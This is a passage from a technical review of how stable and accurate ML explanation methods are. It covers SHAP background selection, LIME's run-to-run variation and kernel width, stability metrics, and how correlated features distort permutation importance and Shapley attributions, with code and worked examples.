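Choosing rows more carefully might work as well as choosing more of them. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, select rows with kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small set of real rows whose distribution matches the full dataset as closely as possible. It measures the match by finding, within a large family of smooth functions, the one whose average differs most between the small set and the full dataset. If that difference is small, a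 model's average output over the selected rows should be close to its average over all rows.

Baniecki and colleagues tested the approach on more than 50 datasets. It often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many model evaluations, and the selection itself took little time. A Python package named goodpoints does the selection in one line:

```python
from goodpoints import compress

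ids = compress.compresspp_kt(X_train, kernel_type=b"gaussian", g=4)
background = X_train[ids]
```

Here `X_train` is a numerical array. The standard procedure reduces $n$ rows to about $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 200 rows for a dataset of 40,000.

A smaller average error in the attributions doesn't guarantee a more stable feature ranking. Hwang and colleagues compared kernel thinning with random selection at 100 rows each. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 32.0% of run pairs with kernel thinning, compared with 42.9% with random selection. But kernel thinning raised the share slightly on German Credit, from 4.4% to 4.9%, and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes.

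The makeup of a random background varies especially widely when the outcome is rare. With a default rate of 6.7%, a background of 100 borrowers contains about seven defaulters on average, but anything from two to twelve is common. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes a balancing strategy for clinical data with a rare outcome. Fixing the number of rare cases in the background removes this variation. But if half the background rows are defaulters, the attributions explain how an applicant differs from that artificial mixture rather than from a typical borrower.

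### Why k-means gives a steady answer to a different question

SHAP also offers `shap.kmeans`, which clusters similar rows and replaces each cluster with one representative row. KernelSHAP weights each representative by the size of its cluster. The clusters are much the same each time, so results vary much less between runs.

But a model's output for an average row usually differs from its average output over the real rows. Suppose a cluster contains four borrowers with 0, 0, 0 and 4 missed payments, and a model adds 0.4 to the probability of default for anyone with three or more. Missed payments add 0.1 on average across the four borrowers. The cluster's average is one missed payment, which SHAP rounds to the nearest value in the data, 0, so missed payments add nothing for the representative borrower.

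If missed payments don't interact with other features, an applicant with five gets an attribution of 0.3 with the real rows and 0.4 with the representative. An applicant with none gets −0.1 with the real rows, as credit for a clean record, and 0 with the representative. These results are the same on every run. The values computed with the representative are correct Shapley values for a comparison with that borrower, but most users want a comparison with the real borrowers.

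Hwang and colleagues computed reference attributions on Give Me Some Credit using the full training set as the background. K-means gave the steadiest results, but for the decision tree its top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons, compared with 16% for kernel thinning and 6% for random rows.

Across all five model types, the k-means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. The results for neural networks are harder to interpret because the models' outputs didn't always match between the runs being compared. The FT-Transformer's predicted probabilities differed by up to 0.216. The decision tree's outputs did match, so its results are better evidence.

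### What retraining changes

Many networks can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a lender's records contain both monthly income and annual income, which is always twelve times the monthly figure. One training run may produce a network that relies on annual income, and the next a network that relies on monthly income. The two networks make the same predictions for real applicants, but their exact Shapley values differ because SHAP also runs each network on artificial rows in which the two incomes don't match.

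Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper, studied this using data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained many networks with different random seeds, learning rates, sizes and other settings, then explained each one with DeepLift SHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer.

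The most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the networks with a test accuracy above 78%, and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important feature in 9% of them. Attributions often changed sign between networks. Logistic regressions on the same data had stable coefficients under different settings. Kumar and colleagues warn that a developer could train many networks and submit the one whose explanation looks most acceptable.

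The instability may not be quite this bad. 77.88% of customers didn't default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would also be almost 78% accurate. Some of the networks may have learned very little, in which case there's no reason to expect their explanations to agree. If the ranking used signed attributions, a feature with a large effect could also move from most to least important just because its attribution changed sign.

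Kumar and colleagues also scored how similar each pair of networks was, from 0 to 100, in predictions and in explanations. After they accounted for differences in settings, the average was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. The two averages aren't on a common scale, because 0 and 100 mark the least and most similar pairs for predictions and explanations separately.

The seed, which is an arbitrary choice, has a clearer effect. On the credit data, changing it made explanations 3.9 points less similar, but the predictions weren't stable either and became 8.3 points less similar. In a second experiment, with recurrent networks that predicted share returns, changing the seed made explanations 6.4 to 8.0 points less similar and predictions 1.1 to 3.9 points less similar.

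Kumar and colleagues left the explainer's own instability to later research, and the 2026 results from Hwang and colleagues partly address it. They changed the model's seed while keeping the explainer's fixed, and then did the reverse. On German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each, retraining the model generally changed the attributions more than rerunning the explainer did. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, with about 45,000 rows each, the explainer caused more of the change. There were exceptions for some types of model, and four datasets can't show at what size the explainer becomes the larger source of change. The pattern makes sense, though, because a wider range of networks can fit a small dataset equally well.

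The best use of computing time therefore depends on how much training data there is. For a network trained on 45,000 loans, more background rows or repeated runs will probably help most. With 900 loans, they may give a very precise explanation that would change if the network were retrained.

The change in attributions after retraining matters only for some questions. A bank that has to justify a loan decision should explain the network that made it, so what other networks would have done is irrelevant. A researcher who wants to know which factors generally predict default needs attributions from several networks and should report how much they vary.

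Averaging the predictions of several networks can make the model itself more stable. With the same background, the Shapley values of the averaged model are exactly the average of the individual networks' Shapley values. If the networks differ only in their random seeds, averaging ten of them reduces the seed's effect on the attributions by a factor of about three. The bank would then have to make its decisions with the averaged model, because the averaged attributions don't describe any single network.

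## Why does LIME change its answer when it is run again?

LIME draws a new random set of perturbed copies of the input on every run, so each run fits the linear model to different data. Feature selection can turn a small change in the fit into a different list of features. If the kernel gives most copies almost no weight, the fit depends mainly on the few that remain, and chance has more influence on the result.

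LIME's answer also depends on its settings, mainly the kernel width and, for images, the rule for dividing them into patches. Changing either setting changes what LIME estimates, so sampling more perturbed copies of the input won't make the old and new answers agree.

### A curve with no slope

The function $f(x) = x^3$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 0$. Suppose LIME fits a line there, and its copies, once weighted, follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation $s$. With unlimited copies, the slope of the line is

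$$\frac{E[x \cdot x^3]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4}{s^2} = 3s^2.$$

The slope of the best-fitting line is 0.03 for $s = 0.1$ and 3 for $s = 1$. Both are correct over their range, but the 3 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect of a small change in $x$.

A limited number of copies adds random error. With $n$ equally weighted copies, the standard error of the slope is about $6.5s^2/\sqrt{n}$, which gives roughly these results:

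| Width $s$ | Copies | Range of 95% of runs | Slope with unlimited copies | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.7 to 4.3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.87 to 3.13 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.017 to 0.043 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0287 to 0.0313 | 0.03 | 0 |

With 10,000 copies, the runs at $s = 1$ agree closely, but their answer is about 3 instead of 0. The local $R^2$ doesn't reveal the problem, because the line explains 60% of the variation at every width.

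A narrow kernel brings LIME's estimate closer to the true slope but gives most copies almost no weight, because LIME's tabular explainer doesn't draw them close to the input. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the kernel narrows the effective width to 0.1, 5,000 copies provide as much information as about 700 equally weighted ones. With three such features, that number falls to 14.

On a real model, nobody knows the true slope, but a user can still tell random error from dependence on the width by varying the seed and the width separately:

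```python
import numpy as np
from lime.lime_tabular import LimeTabularExplainer
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression

def coefficients(width, seed):
    explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
        X_train, kernel_width=width, random_state=seed)
    e = explainer.explain_instance(
        x, predict_proba, num_features=len(x), num_samples=5000,
        model_regressor=LinearRegression())
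    return [c for _, c in sorted(e.local_exp[1])]

runs = np.array([[coefficients(w, s) for s in range(10)] for w in (1, 2, 4)])
random_error = runs.std(axis=1, ddof=1)
average = runs.mean(axis=1)
```

`random_error` shows how much each coefficient varies between seeds at one width. If the rows of `average` differ by much more than that, the explanation depends on the width.

### Near ties in the feature list

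The lasso, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to select features, adds them one at a time. At each step it picks the feature most strongly correlated with what the linear model hasn't yet explained. If two candidates are almost tied, the random copies determine which one it picks, and that choice affects every later step.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset to explain a random forest with 500 trees. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and selected five features. LIME selected only three features consistently, and their order changed between runs.

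The instability can also vary from case to case. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) ran LIME ten times per case on models of energy systems. The explanations for fault detection were very consistent, but those for a neural network that predicted energy use varied more for cases near the boundary between two building types. This may be because the network's output changes sharply there, so a straight line fits it poorly. In the process-monitoring tests described earlier, LIME was also less stable on neural networks than on XGBoost.

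### When almost every copy has no weight

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced much of LIME's instability on images to the tiny weights it gives altered copies of the image. LIME hides each patch with a probability of one half, so most copies lack about half the picture. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, the library's default for images, their formula gives such a copy a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy with one hidden patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about one copy in 50,000 has one hidden patch or none.

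LIME's final regression also has a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. When the weights are this small, the penalty outweighs the data, so the coefficients end up close to zero and their order is mostly noise.

On photographs from ImageNet, the overlap between the top 20 patches from two runs was only about 0.4 on the Jaccard index (where 1 means identical lists), even when LIME used more than 2,000 perturbed copies of each photograph. The $R^2$ was close to zero.

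Tan and colleagues' calculation uses Euclidean distance, whereas the LIME library's image explainer uses cosine distance by default. With cosine distance, the same formula gives a half-hidden image a weight of about 0.25, so a kernel width of 0.25 doesn't necessarily cause this collapse. It's worth checking the distance measure and the kernel width before blaming the number of copies.

The number of patches also affects how much the answer changes between runs. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that image LIME without the penalty converges to a fixed answer as the number of copies grows. The number of copies needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by at least 128. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real images may need far fewer copies.

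### Dividing a page into regions

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how the division into patches affects LIME on scanned documents. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to sort scans into 16 categories, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

Quickshift and SLIC, two common algorithms for LIME, group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Telnoff and colleagues compared them with regular grids and with boxes around the text found by text-recognition software. They repeated LIME with new random copies and scored consistency as the average rank correlation between every pair of runs, where 1 means the same ranking every time.

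They also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the network's confidence. The insertion test starts with a masked page and restores the regions from most to least important. A good explanation raises the network's confidence quickly and scores high. The deletion test masks the regions in the same order, and a low score is better.

| Division of the page | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
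|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes plus 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes plus 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Much of the gain in stability seems to come from having fewer regions, although Telnoff and colleagues credit regions that match the structure of a document. The plain 4×4 grid, which does not follow the text, was the most consistent of all, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less consistent than SLIC.

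The text boxes beat the plain grid on the other three measures, so they probably help LIME find the parts of the page that matter. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as one extra region. This drop suggests that the test depends heavily on how it treats the background.

A better division can also expose a fault in the model. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their category. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. LIME with SLIC ranked it among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst would probably have missed it.

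### Two indices for repeated runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of LIME's stability across repeated runs on the same case. Both range from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether LIME selects the same features. If $F_a$ and $F_b$ are the sets of features in runs $a$ and $b$, each with $p$ features, then over $m$ runs

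$$\text{VSI} = 100 \cdot \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a<b} \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}.$$

Two runs that share six of their seven features have a VSI of 86. The VSI doesn't account for the order, size or sign of the coefficients. Its lowest realistic value also depends on the number of features. For example, runs that each picked seven of 20 features at random would have an average VSI of 35.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across the runs where LIME selected that feature. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each run, then finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over all features.

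Imprecise runs can score well on the CSI because wide intervals overlap easily. If a coefficient is 0.30 ± 0.25 in one run and −0.10 ± 0.20 in the next, the CSI counts this as agreement even though the sign has changed. The CSI also excludes runs in which LIME doesn't select a feature, so a feature selected in only two of ten runs can get a perfect score, although the VSI will show that the selection is unstable.

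Visani and colleagues tried the indices on gradient-boosted trees trained on loan applications from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, with seven of the model's 20 features in each explanation. The runs agreed when the settings were suitable, but a badly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty produced inconsistent explanations of the same decision, which the indices detected. Each test took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The *lime stability* package on PyPI calculates both indices.

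### How far down the ranking can a user trust?

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how many of the top features have a reliable order. They run an explainer 50 times and estimate a distribution of attributions for each feature. The distance between two features' distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

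which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if every pair among its top $k$ features has a distance of at least 0.9, and $k$ is the largest number for which this holds. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that threshold requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Conti and colleagues explained 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phone prices and customer churn. For each case they compared how many top features LIME and SHAP could reliably put in order:

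| Dataset | Random forest: SHAP at least as stable | Random forest: LIME at least as stable | Support vector machine: SHAP at least as stable | Support vector machine: LIME at least as stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% | 80% | 30% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% | 97% | 17% |

Some pairs of figures add up to more than 100% because ties count for both explainers. A decision tree and a logistic regression produced similar results, but the study didn't include a neural network.

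SHAP's attributions were almost identical across runs for Churn and Diabetes. But Conti and colleagues kept the background data fixed, which removes one of SHAP's main sources of instability. SHAP's advantage over LIME may be smaller for users who redraw the background on each run, as Hwang and colleagues did.

LIME can sometimes identify a reliable group of features without reliably ordering the features within it. For the random forest on Churn, the top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but the top four in only about 30%. In such cases, it would be better to report six unranked features than an exact top four.

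### More copies, a fixed seed, or no random copies

Drawing more perturbed copies of the input reduces random error, and S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, calculates how many are needed. Each time the lasso adds a feature, S-LIME tests whether the best candidate would probably beat the runner-up again with fresh copies. If the test gives a p-value of 0.20 with 1,000 copies and the user requires 0.05, the number of copies must rise by a factor of $(1.645/0.842)^2 \approx 3.8$, to about 3,800.

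Generating enough copies to separate two features can take a lot of computation. If the features are equally important, no number of copies will separate them, so Zhou and colleagues suggest capping the number. Reporting such features as tied would be more accurate than ranking them.

As with KernelSHAP, fixing the random seed makes LIME's answer repeatable but does not remove the random error. In the cubic example with $s = 1$ and 100 copies, one seed might give a slope of 2.1 and another 3.9. A user who fixed the first seed would get 2.1 every time and would not see how much the slope varies.

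DLIME, a variant from 2019, doesn't use random copies. It clusters the training data and fits the linear model to real rows close to the input, so the answer never changes. But Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the original model poorly where there are few training rows. For example, an unusual loan applicant could get a stable explanation based on people who aren't very similar to them.

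### Tuning the kernel width

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) shows that making LIME's explanations more stable can make them fit the model less well. On a curved toy function, a wider kernel raised the stability of the coefficients (CSI) but lowered the local fit ($R^2$). OptiLIME lets the user choose a target $R^2$, such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. In the toy example, it tried 20 random widths and 40 more chosen by an optimisation algorithm.

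This makes the compromise explicit, but it relies on $R^2$ falling as the kernel widens. For $x^3$ at 0, $R^2$ is 0.6 at every width, so no width reaches a target of 0.9, and every width meets a target of 0.6, whether the slope it gives is 0.03 or 3. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the choice of width unsettled and says that setting a reasonable one is difficult or even impossible without knowing the shape of the model's output.

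Visani and colleagues also recommend removing the ridge penalty. The penalty helps with noisy data, but the copies' outputs contain no noise because they come straight from the model. At narrow widths, the default penalty flattened the fitted line and sharply reduced $R^2$. Replacing the default regression with `LinearRegression()`, as in the code above, removes the penalty, but enough copies must then have non-negligible weight to determine every coefficient.

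### Intervals around the coefficients

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME, which adds a credible interval to each coefficient, a range that should contain the value with a stated probability. With the same kernel and perturbed copies of the input, its central estimate matches LIME's.

Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked how often the intervals contained LIME's answer with 10,000 copies. On two tabular datasets and two sets of images, the intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The image models were neural networks.

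BayesLIME can also forecast how many more copies it needs. After $S$ initial copies with a weighted squared error of $s_S^2$ and an average weight of $\bar\pi$, the number still needed for a 95% interval of ±$W$ is about

$$G = \frac{4 s_S^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S.$$

Suppose 200 copies give an error of 0.02 and an average weight of 0.5. An interval of ±0.05 needs 46 more copies, but ±0.01 needs about 5,950 more. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the precision required, so any fixed number of copies would be too large for some images and too small for others.

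Slack and colleagues reduce computation further by choosing copies for which the linear model's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the fit stabilised after a couple of hundred model calls, compared with over 1,000 when copies were chosen at random. They also report that stability improved by 53% on average, but this is stability under slight changes to the input, not across repeated runs of LIME on the same input.

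The interval covers only the random error. For the cubic function with $s = 1$, it would shrink around 3 as copies are added and exclude the true slope of 0. BayesLIME reports a separate error term for the mismatch between the line and the model. That term doesn't disappear with more copies, so users should check it as well as the interval.

### Do the stable versions describe the model accurately?

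A stable explanation can still be wrong, as with ST-SHAP. Conti and colleagues point out that a completely wrong explainer can get the highest possible score on their measure.

Tan and colleagues' GLIME tries to improve both. One version builds the weights into the sampling, so every copy counts equally. Another adds small random noise to the image instead of hiding patches. Tan and colleagues report that both versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25, and that GLIME fitted the model better than LIME did.

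The result for the first version needs caution because, at that width, its formula hides each patch with a probability of about one in nine million. A run with 400 copies would almost always consist of 400 unaltered images, so the regression would give every patch the same coefficient. Such runs agree perfectly but contain no information about the patches. The noise-based version doesn't have this problem, but it measures the effect of small changes in pixels rather than of removing part of the picture.

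Replacing the straight line with a curved surrogate can also improve the fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) did this and also sampled copies closer to the input. This method's errors were lower and varied less than LIME's for three types of classifier, including a neural network.

*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* replaces LIME's linear model with a decision tree to explain classifiers that detect network attacks. With normally distributed copies, the $R^2$ for an XGBoost model was as low as 0.047 with ridge regression and close to 1 with the tree. But a deep tree can memorise the copies it learned from, so this $R^2$ would need checking on new copies. The tree's top ten features could also change between runs, and for one classifier their average overlap across 30 runs was only 0.71.

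Even when LIME's explanation fits fresh copies well, it may not support the conclusion a user draws from it. If LIME lists income and age as the reasons for a rejection, a user may conclude that the model treats other applicants with the same income and age similarly. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that LIME can fit well on average over the neighbourhood and still be unreliable for this group. Testing the user's conclusion requires new copies that keep income and age fixed and vary everything else.

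## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

Permutation importance, KernelSHAP and LIME all create artificial rows of data. If features are correlated, many of these rows describe something that can't exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

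KernelSHAP can create a pregnant man by keeping a man's sex and taking "pregnant" from a background row. LIME changes each feature separately, so any two can have incompatible values. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that if each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, LIME can produce people with two occupations or none. Storing occupation as one column of codes and listing it under `categorical_features` prevents this, but LIME still draws the occupation without regard to the person's age or education.

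Sometimes one feature is computed from others. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), for example, each image's density is calculated from its size, width and length. Shuffling the density column gives most images a density that contradicts their other measurements.

Training only tests a network's predictions on real rows, so two networks can agree on every real row and differ by any amount on impossible ones. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Patel cites earlier work in which both LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for a biased model.

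LIME examines the model close to real data if its kernel is narrow, but the LIME library's default kernel for tables is wide. Hooker and Mentch's view that LIME avoids the problem by staying close to real data therefore doesn't hold for the default. In the lender's model with 41 columns, moving one of two correlated features from one standard deviation above average to one below reduces a copy's weight by less than a fifth.

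### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target is equal to both. Any model of the form $f = a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ then predicts perfectly. Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with an independent value $x_1'$ from another row, which raises the mean squared error by

$$E\bigl[a^2(x_1' - x_1)^2\bigr] = 2a^2.$$

For $x_2$ the increase is $2(1-a)^2$. The table also shows KernelSHAP's attributions for the input (1, 1), using a background with an average of 0.

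| Model | Shuffle $x_1$ | Shuffle $x_2$ | Shuffle both together | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 and −1 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 200 | 162 | 2 | 10 and −9 |

Neither a test on real data nor the additivity check can distinguish these models. A neural network can produce the same predictions on real data in even more ways, because it can add any function that is zero whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal.

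Correlation can therefore distort permutation importance in either direction. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) warns that permutation importance can understate a feature that is correlated with another, because the model can get much of the same information from the other feature. This happens in the averaging model, where each copy scores 0.5 but the pair scores 2. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a redundant feature's importance need not fall to zero even as the correlation approaches 1. In the last model of the table, each copy scores far more than the pair. The direction of the distortion depends on how training divided the weight between the copies. Meta-models in stacked models are especially prone to this distortion, because their inputs are several predictions of the same target.

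### Why more shuffles don't help

Repeating the shuffle shows how much the score depends on the random order, but every order creates the same kinds of impossible rows. With 10,000 rows, the increase in error from shuffling $x_1$ would typically vary by only about 0.02 around 2 for the first model, and by about 0.005 around 0.5 for the averaging model. Both scores look precise, but the first is four times the second even though the models make identical predictions. Retraining the network with a few different seeds is more informative than repeating the shuffle, because it can show whether the importance moves from one copy to the other.

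Permutation importance also depends on whether it is calculated on training or test data. If a network has memorised some borrowers' application numbers, shuffling that column in the training data breaks the memorised link to the outcome and raises the error. For new borrowers, the numbers are unrelated to the outcome, so shuffling them doesn't change the error on average. Permutation importance on held-out data therefore measures which features help the network predict new cases, but shuffling correlated features still creates impossible rows.

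The choice of score determines how much a few extreme predictions count. In the table, a weight of 10 on $x_1$ increases squared error 100 times as much as a weight of 1 does, whereas it would increase absolute error only 10 times as much. For classifiers, accuracy counts each wrong answer once, but log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, adds 6.9 for a single row if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.001. A feature can therefore rank high on log loss because of a few confident predictions for impossible rows.

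### What simulations found for neural networks

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou tested permutation importance on simulated data in a 2021 journal article. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features, $x_1$ to $x_5$, had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The researchers trained random forests, linear models and neural networks with one layer of 20 units on 2,000 rows at a time.

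When the features were independent, all three types of model gave the right ranking. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked them above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the right ranking because they extrapolate correctly into regions without data.

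More data reduced the overrating of $x_1$ and $x_2$ but did not always eliminate it. In a version where they had a weight of only 0.8, they were no longer overrated in larger samples if the correlation was weak. If the correlation was strong, their average rank (counted from the least important feature) never fell below 5, although ranking the features by weight would put them at 4.

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on a simpler problem in which only $x_1$ affected the target and $x_2$ was correlated with it. Predictions varied much more between networks in regions without data. This variation inflates importances even if the errors average to zero across networks, because squared errors can't cancel. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the predictions for artificial rows adds 0.09 to the mean squared error.

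Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a better result for neural networks. The importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to 0.167, their value for independent features, and only the random forest inflated them. The networks had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 on new data, so they had probably learned the weighted sum almost exactly and also predicted well for the impossible rows. Networks can avoid the inflation, but users can't rely on this when the true function is unknown.

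The two studies also define the correct importance differently. Hooker and Mentch judge importances by the weights in the formula, which makes 0.167 correct. Borgonovo and colleagues want to measure what a feature contributes beyond the information in the other features. By that definition the correct value is 0.033, so ordinary permutation importance is five times too high even for a network that extrapolates perfectly.

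Borgonovo and colleagues found inflated importance scores for a neural network on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. Access to major roads scored about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with a method that avoids impossible rows. Road access and property tax were the top two features with both methods, so the inflation affected the size of the scores more than the top of the ranking.

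A linear regression with interaction terms had much bigger problems, even though it was the most accurate model on test data, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 compared with 0.85 for the network. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP gave the property tax rate an attribution of 448. Some of the artificial rows used to calculate this number had predicted prices of about −1,000, so good accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for artificial rows.

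Users can check for this by comparing the model's predictions for artificial rows with those for real ones. If real predictions range from 5 to 50 and artificial ones reach −1,000, the attributions aren't usable. The check can miss subtler problems. In the averaging model, for example, all the predictions for artificial rows are in the normal range. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has biased a permutation score. In simulations, the test showed no sign of bias for independent features, and its results reflected the inflated scores of correlated features.

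### Marginal or conditional replacement?

SHAP researchers disagree about how to fill in absent features. By default, KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement, which draws values without regard to the features that are present. Conditional replacement draws only values that fit those features, so if "pregnant" is present and sex is absent, sex is filled in as female.

Conditional replacement gives the two identical features 0.5 each with every model in the table. Knowing either copy reveals the other, so whichever joins the coalition first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orderings. The result no longer depends on how the network behaves on impossible rows. But $x_2$ gets half the credit even when the model is $f = x_1$, which never uses it. With the same model, if the two features were normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.5, $x_2$ would get 0.25.

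Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the conditional definition in Lundberg and Lee's theory was wrong, and that their software was right to use marginal replacement. They reason that the numbers a user types into a model cause its output, whatever the causal links between age, income and health in the real world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they would normally be, as marginal replacement does.

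Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal replacement came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight multiplied by its value's distance from the average, which is what marginal replacement calculates for a linear model. The experiments therefore illustrate their argument but don't independently support it.

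In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. If a bank rejects a loan, the applicant wants to know how the bank's model works. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average, in the order of their attributions. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test somewhat favours marginal replacement, because it changes one feature at a time and leaves the rest alone, whereas a real applicant who earns more may also borrow less.

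Biologists often want to learn about the world rather than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the model had dropped.

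Giving credit to unused features can also help detect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave credit to body-mass index, which is correlated with these features, even though the model didn't use it. The same method could reveal that a lending model relies on stand-ins for ethnicity, although a simple table of correlations might show this too.

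Later work has mostly accepted that the two methods answer different questions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends conditional replacement for finding which features carry information about the prediction in real data, and treats the impossible rows of marginal replacement as a real drawback for that purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers state which version they used. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach that accounts for how a change in one feature causes changes in others, and separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect one. This approach requires some knowledge of the causal relations between the features.

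Explanations may be easier to understand when the method replaces absent features in a simpler way. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew every absent feature independently. But drawing them independently creates even more impossible rows than KernelSHAP, which takes all the absent values from the same background row and so keeps them consistent with one another.

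### Is conditional replacement practical for a neural network?

Conditional replacement is harder to compute because nobody knows the true conditional distribution. The software must estimate which values are plausible for each coalition, and errors in that estimate become errors in the attributions. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says these distributions are hard to model when there are many features.

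The R package shapr offers several ways to estimate conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests using large networks already trained on many other tables. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, neither shapr nor xplainfi, a package for global importances, provides confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional Shapley importances.

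In the gene experiment, preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues saved time by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Marginal replacement then identified about as many of the right genes, and fitting the model took seconds. All of their models were linear, so these results may not carry over to neural networks.

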